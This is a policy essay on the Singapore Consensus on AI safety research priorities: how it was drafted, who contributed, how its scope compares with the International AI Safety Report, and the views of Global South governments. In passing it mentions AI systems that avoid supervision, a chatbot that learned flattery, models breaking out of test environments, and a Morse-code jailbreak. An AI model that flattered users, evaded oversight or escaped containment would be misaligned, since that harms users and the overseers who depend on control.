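The International AI Safety Report summarises what scientists know about AI risks, while the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists what they should study next. The first edition came out of a one-day meeting that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised edition that July. More than 100 people attended each meeting. Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI but not AI policy research.

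### Why Singapore wanted the meeting

Singapore doesn't build the most advanced chips or models, as its digital minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged when she opened the first meeting. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) argued that citizens would live with the effects of AI "without much say over who shapes its trajectory", but that a small country could still prepare for it and contribute. The timing was also convenient because about 8,500 people were coming to Singapore for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so many of the scientists probably had another reason to be in town.

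A year later, Teo (2026) was more open about the commercial motive, calling safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. Singapore can't outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it hopes that companies and researchers will come because they trust how it manages the technology. Teo also worried about dependence on foreign AI. If a foreign system fails in a Singaporean hospital, for instance, officials may have little idea how it works. She hoped that small countries acting together could influence international norms, even though none could shape AI development alone. A short meeting lets Singapore pursue these aims at little expense.

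Singapore also has working relations with both main AI powers, so American and Chinese researchers can meet there without either group appearing to be the other's guest. By 2025 it had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance and had discussed AI safety with China. China has since invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), the government was still considering the invitation in September 2026.

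Some of the organisers also wanted to show that people agree about AI safety. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit that February had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought Singapore had been clever to show that they did. The Singapore Conference on AI's official website, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives a similar goal, to "demonstrate substantial consensus". But organisers who set out to demonstrate agreement have less reason to record objections than organisers who want to find out how much agreement there is.

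### Twelve days after the meeting

According to Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft of the first edition, combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. The organisers sent it to all the participants, who came from 11 countries. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. Five writing coordinators worked on it, two of them from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator.

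The paper came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting on 26 April. That is very little time to reorganise a long technical document, so the committee's draft probably fixed most of the structure before the meeting. Participants could still have changed a lot within that structure, especially if the written comments began early. Nobody outside the process can tell how much they changed without seeing the draft or the comments.

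The second edition took longer, with about two months between the meeting and publication. The five questions can be only partly answered. It is fairly clear who set the scope and who drafted the text, but neither edition's account of its process explains how the organisers chose the participants or who decided when two comments conflicted.

### Agreement without a vote

ISO, which publishes international standards, uses "consensus" to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, while in politics the word sometimes means unanimity. The two editions of the Singapore Consensus include no vote, no list of objections and no threshold for how much support an item needed. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents the first edition as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts", which implies that all of them endorsed it. Tegmark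 and colleagues more modestly describe the text as bringing together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

The Singapore Consensus lists contributors, not signatories. A scientist who disagrees with a Dialogues statement can decline to sign it, and a panellist who disagrees with a passage in the Report can ask for a printed dissent. If a contributor objected to one of the Singapore priorities, the published list doesn't show whether the writers accepted the objection, rejected it or never answered.

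The consensus most likely means that every item had a good number of supporters and nobody fought hard to remove it. That isn't difficult to achieve with a list, because adding a topic takes nothing away from the others until somebody has to divide a budget. Suppose two researchers each have $10 million to spend and both endorse testing, safer design and control. One puts $8 million into testing, the other puts $8 million into control, and each splits the remaining $2 million equally between the other two topics. They endorse the same list but disagree about where $7 million of each budget should go.

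The conclusion of the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports a high level of agreement on priorities, but adds that contributors disagree about how best to prioritise the research objectives. The 2026 edition comes closer to a ranking than the first did, singling out three subjects as critical after the year's events: growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and AI systems that undermine tests and oversight.

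Agreement on a list is still useful because it shows research funders that people at OpenAI, Tsinghua University and the British government consider the same problems worth studying. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on the list, since a sceptic can support the research expecting its results to be reassuring. Tegmark and colleagues note that some experts think loss of control is implausible within several years while others think it likely, and they treat this disagreement as a reason for more research.

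### Three areas, then four

The first edition sorts its research topics into three areas. One of them, risk assessment, estimates how likely and severe harms are. One method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. Tegmark and colleagues also want better measurement, because current tests miss a lot. They cite a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release.

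Development covers everything before release. Engineers have to specify how a system should behave, build it to match and then verify that it does. Each step can go wrong. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them, because approval was a poor description of what the developers wanted. The Singapore Consensus also suggests limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, because the three together make it hard to control. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, so it is unlikely to escape human control.

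The third area, control, deals with systems already in use. Research topics include monitoring model behavior, tracing AI-generated content and building reliable off-switches. One of the harder problems is how a person or a weaker system can supervise a stronger system that may try to avoid supervision.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area. It covers preparing hospitals, banks, power companies and the public for AI failures and misuse that aren't prevented. The first edition had only a short section on the subject, in its control area. The new edition gave it more prominence because incidents were growing and prevention alone wasn't enough. It estimated that open-weight models, which developers can't recall, were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

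IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the organiser's page for the second meeting, gives similar reasons for the update, including AI-generated sexual images, scams and cyberattacks. It also expects a rapid increase in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. The second edition therefore has a companion report on managing their risks, with ten principles:

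- For design and development: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- For testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- For operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Least privilege means an agent gets only the access it needs. An agent that books a company's flights needs the travel calendar but not the payroll. Interruptibility means someone can stop the agent halfway through a task. The companion report draws on practices at leading developers and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The report acknowledges that some principles, such as those for groups of agents, rest on much less evidence than others.

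The companion report extends the project from what researchers should find out, the subject of the main text, to what companies should do now. That probably makes it more useful to a business about to install an agent. It also gives the companies that supplied the practices some influence over what counts as good practice.

### What rivals can share

Companies and countries that compete over AI have reasons to keep their research secret. Both editions argue that some safety research is an exception, which they call an "area of mutual interest". Tegmark and colleagues define these areas as research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both.

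Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds that a new model gives criminals real help with making a pathogen. It loses almost nothing by warning a rival in California, and both places are safer if the rival checks its own models. But the laboratory might reasonably withhold the exact method that drew out the dangerous answers, since it could also help an attacker. Tegmark and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that sharing the warning is in everyone's interest, while sharing techniques for eliciting more dangerous abilities may not be.

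This is a sensible basis for cooperation between China and the United States because it doesn't require much trust. It works less well when safety research also improves a product. A method that stops an AI agent from making mistakes reduces accidents but also helps sell the agent, so its inventor may prefer not to share it. The 2026 writers see a related problem with research on supervising very capable systems, because this research could let developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. The areas of mutual interest may therefore be narrower than the phrase suggests, and may often exclude the most valuable discoveries.

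### Who held the pen

China and Singapore had much more control over the second edition than over the first. This table counts people by the institution listed beside their names.

| Role | Edition | Western | Chinese | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 2025 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Committee | 2026 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Writing coordinators | 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing coordinators | 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

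All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on. Five of the six new members came from China or Singapore: Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA. Western institutions, which had held a majority of the seats, now held six of 14.

The committee's job also seems to have changed. In 2025 it designed the consultation draft, while in 2026 it received the draft for comments along with all the other participants. The second edition doesn't identify who prepared that draft, but it names three lead writers, who probably did most of the drafting: Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. China's three extra committee seats may therefore matter less than Galeev's position. In 2025, no Chinese organisation had supplied even a writing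 coordinator.

IMDA and the Future of Life Institute also had a large part in the second edition. IMDA provided a committee member, two writing coordinators and four of the seven people in the secretariat, so Singaporean officials were more closely involved in the writing than British officials are in the Report, where they mainly handle administration. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had seven people on the list, more than any organisation except IMDA. They include its president, Tegmark, whom the first edition listed under MIT.

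A reader who sees a list of more than 100 scientists may not realise that the people coordinating the text include staff of a campaign group and a regulator. Both organisations would have reasons to want the research that the Consensus recommends, but none of this shows that the institute or the Singaporean government pushed through items that others opposed.

On Arnstein's ladder, most contributors are at roughly the same level as the Report's panellists, because they can advise but have no formal share in the decision. Concordia AI and IMDA are higher, close to partnership, because both have people on the committee, among the writing coordinators and in the secretariat. The Consensus gives Chinese experts a larger role in writing than the Report does, and does so more openly than the Dialogues do. In both editions, every committee member and writing coordinator came from an institution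 in the West, China or Singapore.

### Counting the contributors

The next table includes committee members, writing coordinators and other contributors, with each person counted once. It leaves out five people whom the 2026 edition lists only as secretariat, because the first edition had no such list. People with two institutions are placed by the first one, and international organisations by their headquarters. A few placements are debatable, so some figures could be off by one or two.

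| Location of institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 7 |
| Canada | 8 | 5 |
| EU, Switzerland and Australia | 8 | 7 |
| *Western total* | *72* | *53* |
| Singapore | 21 | 29 |
| China | 15 | 21 |
| Japan and South Korea | 4 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

The Western share fell from 64% to 46% in a year, or to 51% if all six unclear cases were Western. Some of the drop is because Singaporeans could easily attend a meeting in Singapore, but the Western share also fell among non-Singaporeans, from 78% to 62%.

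The Chinese group grew from 15 contributors in 2025 to 21 in 2026 and included Chinese companies for the first time. The number listed under Tsinghua University fell from eight to three, while Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the AI security firm RealAI each had a contributor. Companies would have to do much of the sharing that the Consensus recommends, so their participation probably matters more than that of a few additional professors. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, two of China's best-known developers of open-weight models, are on neither list.

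India's two contributors were Abhishek Aggarwal of its IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation that also reviewed the Report. Singapore had announced the second meeting at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The announcement may have helped bring them in, though neither had a role in coordinating the text.

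It isn't clear whether Africa was represented. The only possible African participant is Stephanie Kasaon of Action Lab, for which the list gives no country. Latin America's only visible link is Nayat Sanchez-Pi, whom the first edition lists under the French research institute Inria and its Chilean branch. The second edition reports participants from 13 countries, up from 11, without explaining how the organisers counted them. Euronews included the EU among the 11. The institutions on the 2026 list represent 11 identifiable countries plus the EU, so the unclear cases may include at least one more country.

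Even if Action Lab is African, one contributor in 115 would be a very small share for a continent of about 1.5 billion people. The 2026 text acknowledges that its contributors came from some parts of the world but not all, that they drafted it in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI.

### The same people three times

The four founders of the Dialogues, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, sit on the 2026 committee. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three are senior advisers to it. Xue Lan and Tse, who regularly sign the Dialogues' statements, are on the committee too. At least six of the committee's 14 members have therefore signed a Dialogues statement, and Zhou took part in the Shanghai meeting without signing.

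The overlap extends to the writers. Mindermann, who helped lead the Report's first edition, has coordinated the writing of both editions of the Consensus. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI wrote for the Report in 2026 and was a writing coordinator and secretariat member for the Consensus. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Report, and Jaan Tallinn, whose grants have paid for much of the Dialogues' work, both contributed to the second edition of the Consensus.

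Using the same people makes sense because they know which words caused trouble last time, and a Chinese scientist who has already negotiated with Bengio doesn't have to start by working out whether he is sincere. The three efforts also have different purposes. The Report collects evidence, the Consensus turns gaps in that evidence into a research agenda, and the Dialogues call for government action. Separate groups would probably spend a lot of time repeating each other's discussions.

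But the overlap in authorship makes agreement between the three texts much less informative. An official in Brasília who reads in all three that loss of control deserves serious attention should count this as closer to one expert confirmation than three, because many of the same people shaped all of them. The evidence the texts cite may still be sound, but the number of texts is little indication of how widely other scientists share that judgement.

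The wider contributor list is much more open to newcomers than the committee, which had no departures. Only 36 of the 115 contributors counted in 2026 had contributed the year before. Turnover was lower at the Dialogues, where most of the Shanghai signatories had signed before. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose scepticism about superintelligence gave the Report some variety of opinion, are on neither Consensus list.

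Relying on one network also carries a practical risk, because Concordia AI now connects all three efforts to Chinese science. If the Chinese authorities told it to stop working with foreigners, the Dialogues would lose a regular participant, the Report would lose its only writer from a non-Western institution, and the Consensus would lose a lead writer, all at once. The organisers could reduce that risk without dropping anyone, for instance by making someone from India or Brazil who has no part in the other two efforts a lead writer in future.

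### Echoes and offers of money

Singapore's minister Josephine Teo cited the Consensus to governments at the UN's talks on AI as part of the country's response to how little is known about AI risks (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). The UN Development Programme, IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research community, worked to connect the 2026 meeting with those talks.

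The Consensus matches later policy most closely on incident reporting. The second edition recommends shared reporting of serious AI incidents and compares it to aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for sharing such reports, also modelled on aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he made the proposal at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Countries would first agree on incident categories and what to report, then test how to exchange the information securely.

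The Consensus probably played some part in the proposal for a reporting system, since Wong's officials helped to produce it. But the aviation comparison is common in discussions of AI safety, and AI models had broken out of their test environments that summer, which was reason enough to want such a system. There would be better evidence of influence if a government with no role in the Consensus, rather than its host, had taken up one of its recommendations.

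Research funding is a stricter test, because the list is meant to guide research. In her 2026 speech, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She did not specify the funders, amounts or projects.

Other money and partnerships appeared at about the right time, but their connection to the Consensus is weak:

- AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025), a national grant scheme, offered up to S$1.2 million per proposal. It opened its call on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the first meeting, so the meeting can't have caused it. Applicants had until July and could have borrowed ideas from the Consensus.
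- Singapore committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research in January 2026, with responsible AI among the priority areas, as The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reported. That is a national plan for the whole field, and Singapore would probably have adopted something like it anyway.
- IMDA and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to collaborate on safety research, according to Abu Hassan, in *Singapore’s IMDA teams up with Microsoft to strengthen AI safety and security*. Microsoft had sent people to both meetings, which may have helped, but a regulator and a large technology company have plenty of other occasions to talk.

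The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up in July 2025, is an example of a firmer result. The institute says the project's total support has reached £27 million and its first 60 grants have gone out. Its backers include Anthropic and the American funder Schmidt Sciences, which both had people at the first Singapore meeting about three months before the launch. They may have discussed the project there, although a fund of that size normally takes longer than three months to arrange.

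Grants usually leave a public record, unlike private conversations between scientists and ministers. The lack of a named grant therefore counts more against the Consensus than the lack of an official's memo does against the Dialogues. The offers Teo mentioned were recent, and research funders are often slow, so it is too early to conclude that the offers will come to nothing. If they were serious, the names of the funders and the first projects should become public fairly soon.

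## Whose risks are on the agenda

A list of research priorities can influence which problems get funded, so it matters who decided what could go on it. For both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, a few people had largely decided this before most participants joined.

### Scope by inheritance

The committee that prepared the 2025 draft of the Consensus started from the Report and 13 other research agendas. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, credits five of the 13 to the UK's AI safety institute, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and lists the other eight by an author's surname. Two of the eight, Bengio and Hendrycks, are regulars at the Dialogues. Anwar, Reuel, Slattery and Weidinger appear to be well-known papers led from Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Google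 DeepMind respectively. At least 11 of the 13 agendas are therefore Western. The clearest exception is Ji, which appears to be a survey led from Peking University, covering research on making AI systems follow human intentions.

The lead institution is only a rough guide, since papers like these often have dozens of authors. The committee could have ended up with such a list without preferring Western work, because most of the field's prominent research agendas came from a few Western laboratories and universities, and a committee in a hurry would naturally begin with those.

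The Consensus also took its definition of general-purpose AI from the Report and followed the Report's structure. The Report, in turn, justifies its focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier of AI. A researcher from Seoul or Beijing who joined the Singapore meeting in April 2025 was therefore working within limits that dated from a British summit 17 months earlier. India, Kenya and Brazil had endorsed the declaration, so non-Western governments had some part in setting those limits, but most of the scientists who worked within them did not.

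The Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) have also entered Chinese AI law, according to experts at a private discussion in July 2026, as reported by Tanner and colleagues. Haas expected those who frame a problem first to have this kind of influence.

The Consensus leaves out AI policy research, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are necessary but not enough, and that safety will also depend on how societies choose to manage the risks. Research on measuring AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy is still included, because it counts as risk assessment. An economist in São Paulo could therefore find a place on the list for a study of how many call-centre workers a chatbot replaces, but not for a study of whether the chatbot's foreign owner should pay for their retraining.

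### Thirteen risks, then eight

The January 2025 edition of the Report gave 13 kinds of risk a section each. The February 2026 edition has eight.

| Category | Sections in 2025 | Sections in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
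| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the scope is narrower than before, and give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. The footnote omits the two other dropped sections, on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. Those two are the closest to many poorer countries' complaint that a few firms in a few countries build the technology and everyone else has to buy it.

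Both subjects still come up in places. The 2026 edition notes, for instance, that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the wider impacts that the edition reviews, although no section heading mentions it.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for focusing on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One is that these risks are so uncertain that a careful review of the evidence is especially valuable. The other is that a narrower Report would complement other assessments, including the one by the UN's new scientific panel.

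Uncertainty is a good reason to cover loss of control, where experts disagree widely. It is a weaker reason to cover bias in American systems, which researchers have documented at length. Because that research focuses heavily on the United States, much less is known about how a lending model treats borrowers in Nigeria, for example. The same reasoning therefore strongly supports including a section on bias outside the West.

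Dividing the work with the UN panel makes sense as long as the panel covers its share. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the Report, with findings on the environment, human rights and economic effects, among other subjects. It also plans a separate brief on the environment. Officials who need both kinds of evidence now have to read two reports, which is a small inconvenience if each is better for being shorter. Privacy and copyright don't appear in the names of the panel's seven subject areas, so it is less certain that the panel will cover them.

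The Bletchley Declaration recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as well as the risks of frontier AI. It would have supported a broader report just as well, so narrowing the scope was a choice.

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the Report, made one of the better arguments against leaving subjects out of it on a panel in New Delhi that February. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), she says she stays involved because the Report covers more than catastrophes. She worries most about how harms compound. People who fear for their jobs, can't tell which images are real and increasingly let a chatbot make their decisions may stop trusting each other, even if no single harm is a disaster. She also thinks a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system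 is in some ways as important as a biological risk.

Nelson praised the new edition, but her reasoning counts against its narrower scope. If harms compound, a report that leaves out bias, privacy and market concentration will miss some of the combinations. Bengio agreed with her about systemic risks and added that, because so many people will use these systems, those risks could also be catastrophic, only more slowly.

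The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include Research ICT Africa and Paradigm Initiative, has made a similar complaint from outside the project. Responding to a UN consultation, it asked the UN to concentrate on harms that people already experience rather than hypothetical future ones. The coalition was not commenting on the Report, but its objection applies to any document that puts frontier risks first.

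### Eight governments, no common position

In September 2026, governments discussed AI at the UN General Assembly and in a Security Council meeting the same week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 of these governments, eight of them in the Global South.

| Government | What its speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| India | The right of each country to develop its own models and decide how to use them |
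| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| Pakistan | A guarantee that slowing frontier AI won't let a few countries or companies control access |
| Nigeria | Freedom to use AI in health, education and farming |
| South Africa | An African role in writing the rules, and more processing of the continent's minerals at home |
| DR Congo | A fund to build capacity, and attention to the minerals, such as cobalt, that AI depends on |
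| Argentina | No regulation in advance, limited liability for companies that work with AI agents, and tax incentives |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |

Access is the most common theme, but these governments disagree about risk. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would refuse to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Barbados wanted everyone to help write the rules, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wanted as few rules as possible. If an organiser invited one of these governments to speak for the Global South, the message would depend heavily on which one it chose.

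The demands from South Africa and DR Congo also show how much a country's position in the industry affects what it asks for. Both have minerals that the industry needs, so they see AI partly as a question of who profits from the supply chain. A government that can bargain with cobalt has a way to influence AI that most countries lack, even though cobalt falls outside most definitions of AI safety and a committee of computer scientists would be unlikely to list it as a topic.

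Speeches like these are limited evidence of what governments believe. A leader with a few minutes to cover world affairs will mention whatever appeals most to a domestic audience, so leaving out loss of control doesn't prove that the government is indifferent to it.

Researchers and campaign groups in the same countries often have different priorities from their governments. For example, the Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by the Brazilian group Data Privacy Brasil, calls for strong protection for workers as AI changes the economy, and for ways to hold large technology companies to account. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, would be unhappy with both demands.

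CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and GNI, an international human-rights network, have also pressed for AI that works in many languages and for local AI industries. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for protecting local, traditional and indigenous knowledge. It also proposes borrowing the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations, under which every country has duties but those that did most to cause the problem have more.

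Even wider access to AI, the most popular demand, has critics in the South. Urvashi Aneja, who contributed to the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, and her colleague Aarushi Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), they object to the UN's assumption that more access to AI is always good and that limited access is mainly a shortage to fix. They ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether it helps development at all. Views differ within India, where Vaishnaw, writing for the government, treats fair access to computing power and data as essential.

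### The summit in New Delhi

India had a chance to change the agenda when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France dropped "safety" when it named its AI Action Summit a year before India's, so the shift began before the series reached the Global South.

Vaishnaw's foreword to the Report is the clearest short statement of the Indian view. He accepts that safety and security are critical, and endorses tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments that take effect when a system crosses a threshold. He also ties safety to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and asks for "responsible openness" of AI models. These added conditions are consistent with the chapters that follow, and he thinks a country has to meet them before it can act on the chapters' findings.

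Most of the people who discussed the Report in New Delhi were familiar figures, and nobody on the panel that Nelson joined came from an Indian institution. The others on it were Bengio, the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, Adam Beaumont of the UK AI Security Institute and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland, another senior adviser to the Report.

Later the same day, AI Safety Connect and an Indian organisation, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, co-hosted a session on international coordination with Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Teo. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), AI Safety Connect's founder, Nicolas Miailhe, says the group exists partly to "encourage global majority engagement into frontier AI safety". The phrase describes recruiting people to an existing agenda rather than asking them what the agenda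 should be.

Some of the Asian speakers shifted the discussion to weak domestic institutions, which they treated as a more urgent problem than the behaviour of AI laboratories in California. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that safety standards have little effect in a country without an agency able to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to get help early, so that they could build safety into their AI systems from the start.

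On the Report panel, Teo said that South-East Asian countries should begin with "near and present dangers", above all AI-generated images that harm women and children. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about them. She warned that if the discussion seemed too theoretical, her colleagues would lose interest and the region would never build the foundations of cooperation.

This practical argument for a broad agenda should appeal even to people who care only about catastrophes. Suppose ten ministries would walk out of a seminar on superintelligence but would set up a shared system for reporting fake sexual images. Setting up that system would give them contacts, procedures and some trust in each other, which they could draw on when a worse incident came.

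Teo may also have had some effect. In February she named harmful images, cyberattacks and groups of interacting agents as her concerns. Her government later cited the first two among its reasons for updating the Consensus, and the new edition had a companion report on agents. The growing number of incidents also gave the writers reason to cover these risks. Still, this is the best example in any of the three efforts of a non-Western participant's concerns appearing in the final text, although Teo's own officials helped to write that text.

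### What 1,532 submissions can show

The UN consulted a much larger group before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups in Geneva in July 2026. The UN invited anyone to comment through a website. It received 1,532 separate written submissions, according to its *FAQ*. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society organisations sent more than any other group.

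Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported when the meeting opened. Most of the other groups put safety first. Many people would guess nearly the opposite, since critics of AI safety often describe it as a concern of powerful institutions, and governments were the most powerful group.

The survey format makes the result less dramatic. The OECD's response (2026) shows that the question offered seven themes from a General Assembly resolution and let each respondent choose up to four. Respondents did not have to rank them, so "first" presumably means the theme that most members of a group chose. If 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, while 80 of 100 universities chose safety and 78 chose capacity-building, the two groups would appear to disagree even though at least 58 members of each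 had chosen both.

The theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could also cover a rogue system, a biased loan model or a chatbot that gives children bad advice. A Kenyan charity that chose it may have had the last two in mind. The result therefore can't show that people outside government share the fear of losing control of AI expressed in the Dialogues.

The UN consultation doesn't show what the public thinks, or what most organisations think. People who answer one have usually heard of it, have staff who can write a submission and expect somebody to read it. Organised networks can send several overlapping answers. If each of the UN's 193 members had sent one submission, governments would have accounted for only 13% of the total. The figure for Asia includes Japan, Singapore and South Korea, so it isn't a measure of the Global South.

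The consultation is more useful for showing the range of demands, and it is evidence against the idea that the South wants capacity while the North wants safety. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks for both money to build capacity and agreed "AI red lines", a demand it shares with the Dialogues. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, five civil society coalitions also call for capacity development, but they include the capacity to protect human rights as well as technical skills. Requests for "capacity" may therefore refer to different things, such as data centres for a ministry or lawyers for a rights group.

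The General Assembly adopted the seven themes of the UN process by consensus, so every government had some say in them. Safety was one of the seven, and the organisers later grouped the themes into four sets of discussions, one of them on safety. After the meeting, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas where views were converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None was specifically about safety. These were the co-chairs' own observations, not an agreed text, but they suggest that frontier risks get a much smaller share of the agenda when all governments set it.

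In July, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) went further and called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, environmental limits and justice between generations. Governments in the South disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, so it isn't obvious who would lead.

### Can a narrow agenda serve everyone?

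Critics say that extreme risks dominate the three efforts because of who set the agenda. They are largely right about the process. The focus on frontier AI goes back to Bletchley, most of the research agendas behind the Consensus were Western, and the UN, which lets every state take part, ended up with a different balance of risks.

The concern itself is not necessarily Western, however. Chinese laboratories test for self-replication and deception, and a coalition from the Global South wants red lines. Some of the strongest objections to a narrow scope have come from Nelson, an American, and from Ireland's nominee. The split seems to be between people who work on frontier systems and people who work on the effects of ordinary ones, and rich countries and China have more people in the first group.

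Knowing where a worry began also does little to show whether it is justified. If a small group in Oxford and Berkeley was the first to take a danger seriously, its members may have been biased or may have noticed it before others did. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was equally serious regardless of who had predicted something like it.

Defenders of the narrow scope reply that extreme risks affect everyone. Russell argued in New Delhi that governments have to coordinate because the harms cross borders. Teo makes a similar argument using aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it has to care whether aircraft are safe because millions of people pass through its airport. On this view, a Ghanaian can benefit from a good chapter on engineered viruses even if no Ghanaian is on the panel.

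That argument is convincing about dangers but much less convincing about remedies. A clinic in Kampala might run a free, downloadable model on its own computer because its internet connection is unreliable, while a hospital in Boston pays for a subscription to a closed one. A virus designed with AI would threaten both. If governments responded by banning the release of powerful open-weight models, both would be safer, but only the clinic would lose the tool it planned to use. This is what Pakistan means by gatekeeping, and avoiding it is probably part of what Vaishnaw means by responsible openness.

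A milder remedy, such as the London statement's proposal to filter dangerous biology out of training data, would do the clinic very little harm. So people in Kampala and Boston could agree completely about the danger and still have good reason to disagree about some remedies.

A narrow list of dangers can therefore serve everyone if the analysis of remedies includes who bears the burden of them. The 2026 Report already has sections on open-weight models and on building resilience where this analysis would fit. In New Delhi, Bengio suggested adding a step between the science and the political decision, in which scientists, economists and others would set out reasonable policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. For a ban on open-weight models, those consequences would include the effect on the clinic, and the experts would need evidence from places like Kampala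 to estimate them.

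## What it takes to contribute: access to models, testing capacity, money and language

To supply local evidence, researchers in places like Kampala need a salary, an AI model to test, computing power to run it and, for most international meetings, a visa and good English. Without these, an expert on a panel can only comment on other people's findings.

### The price of a researcher

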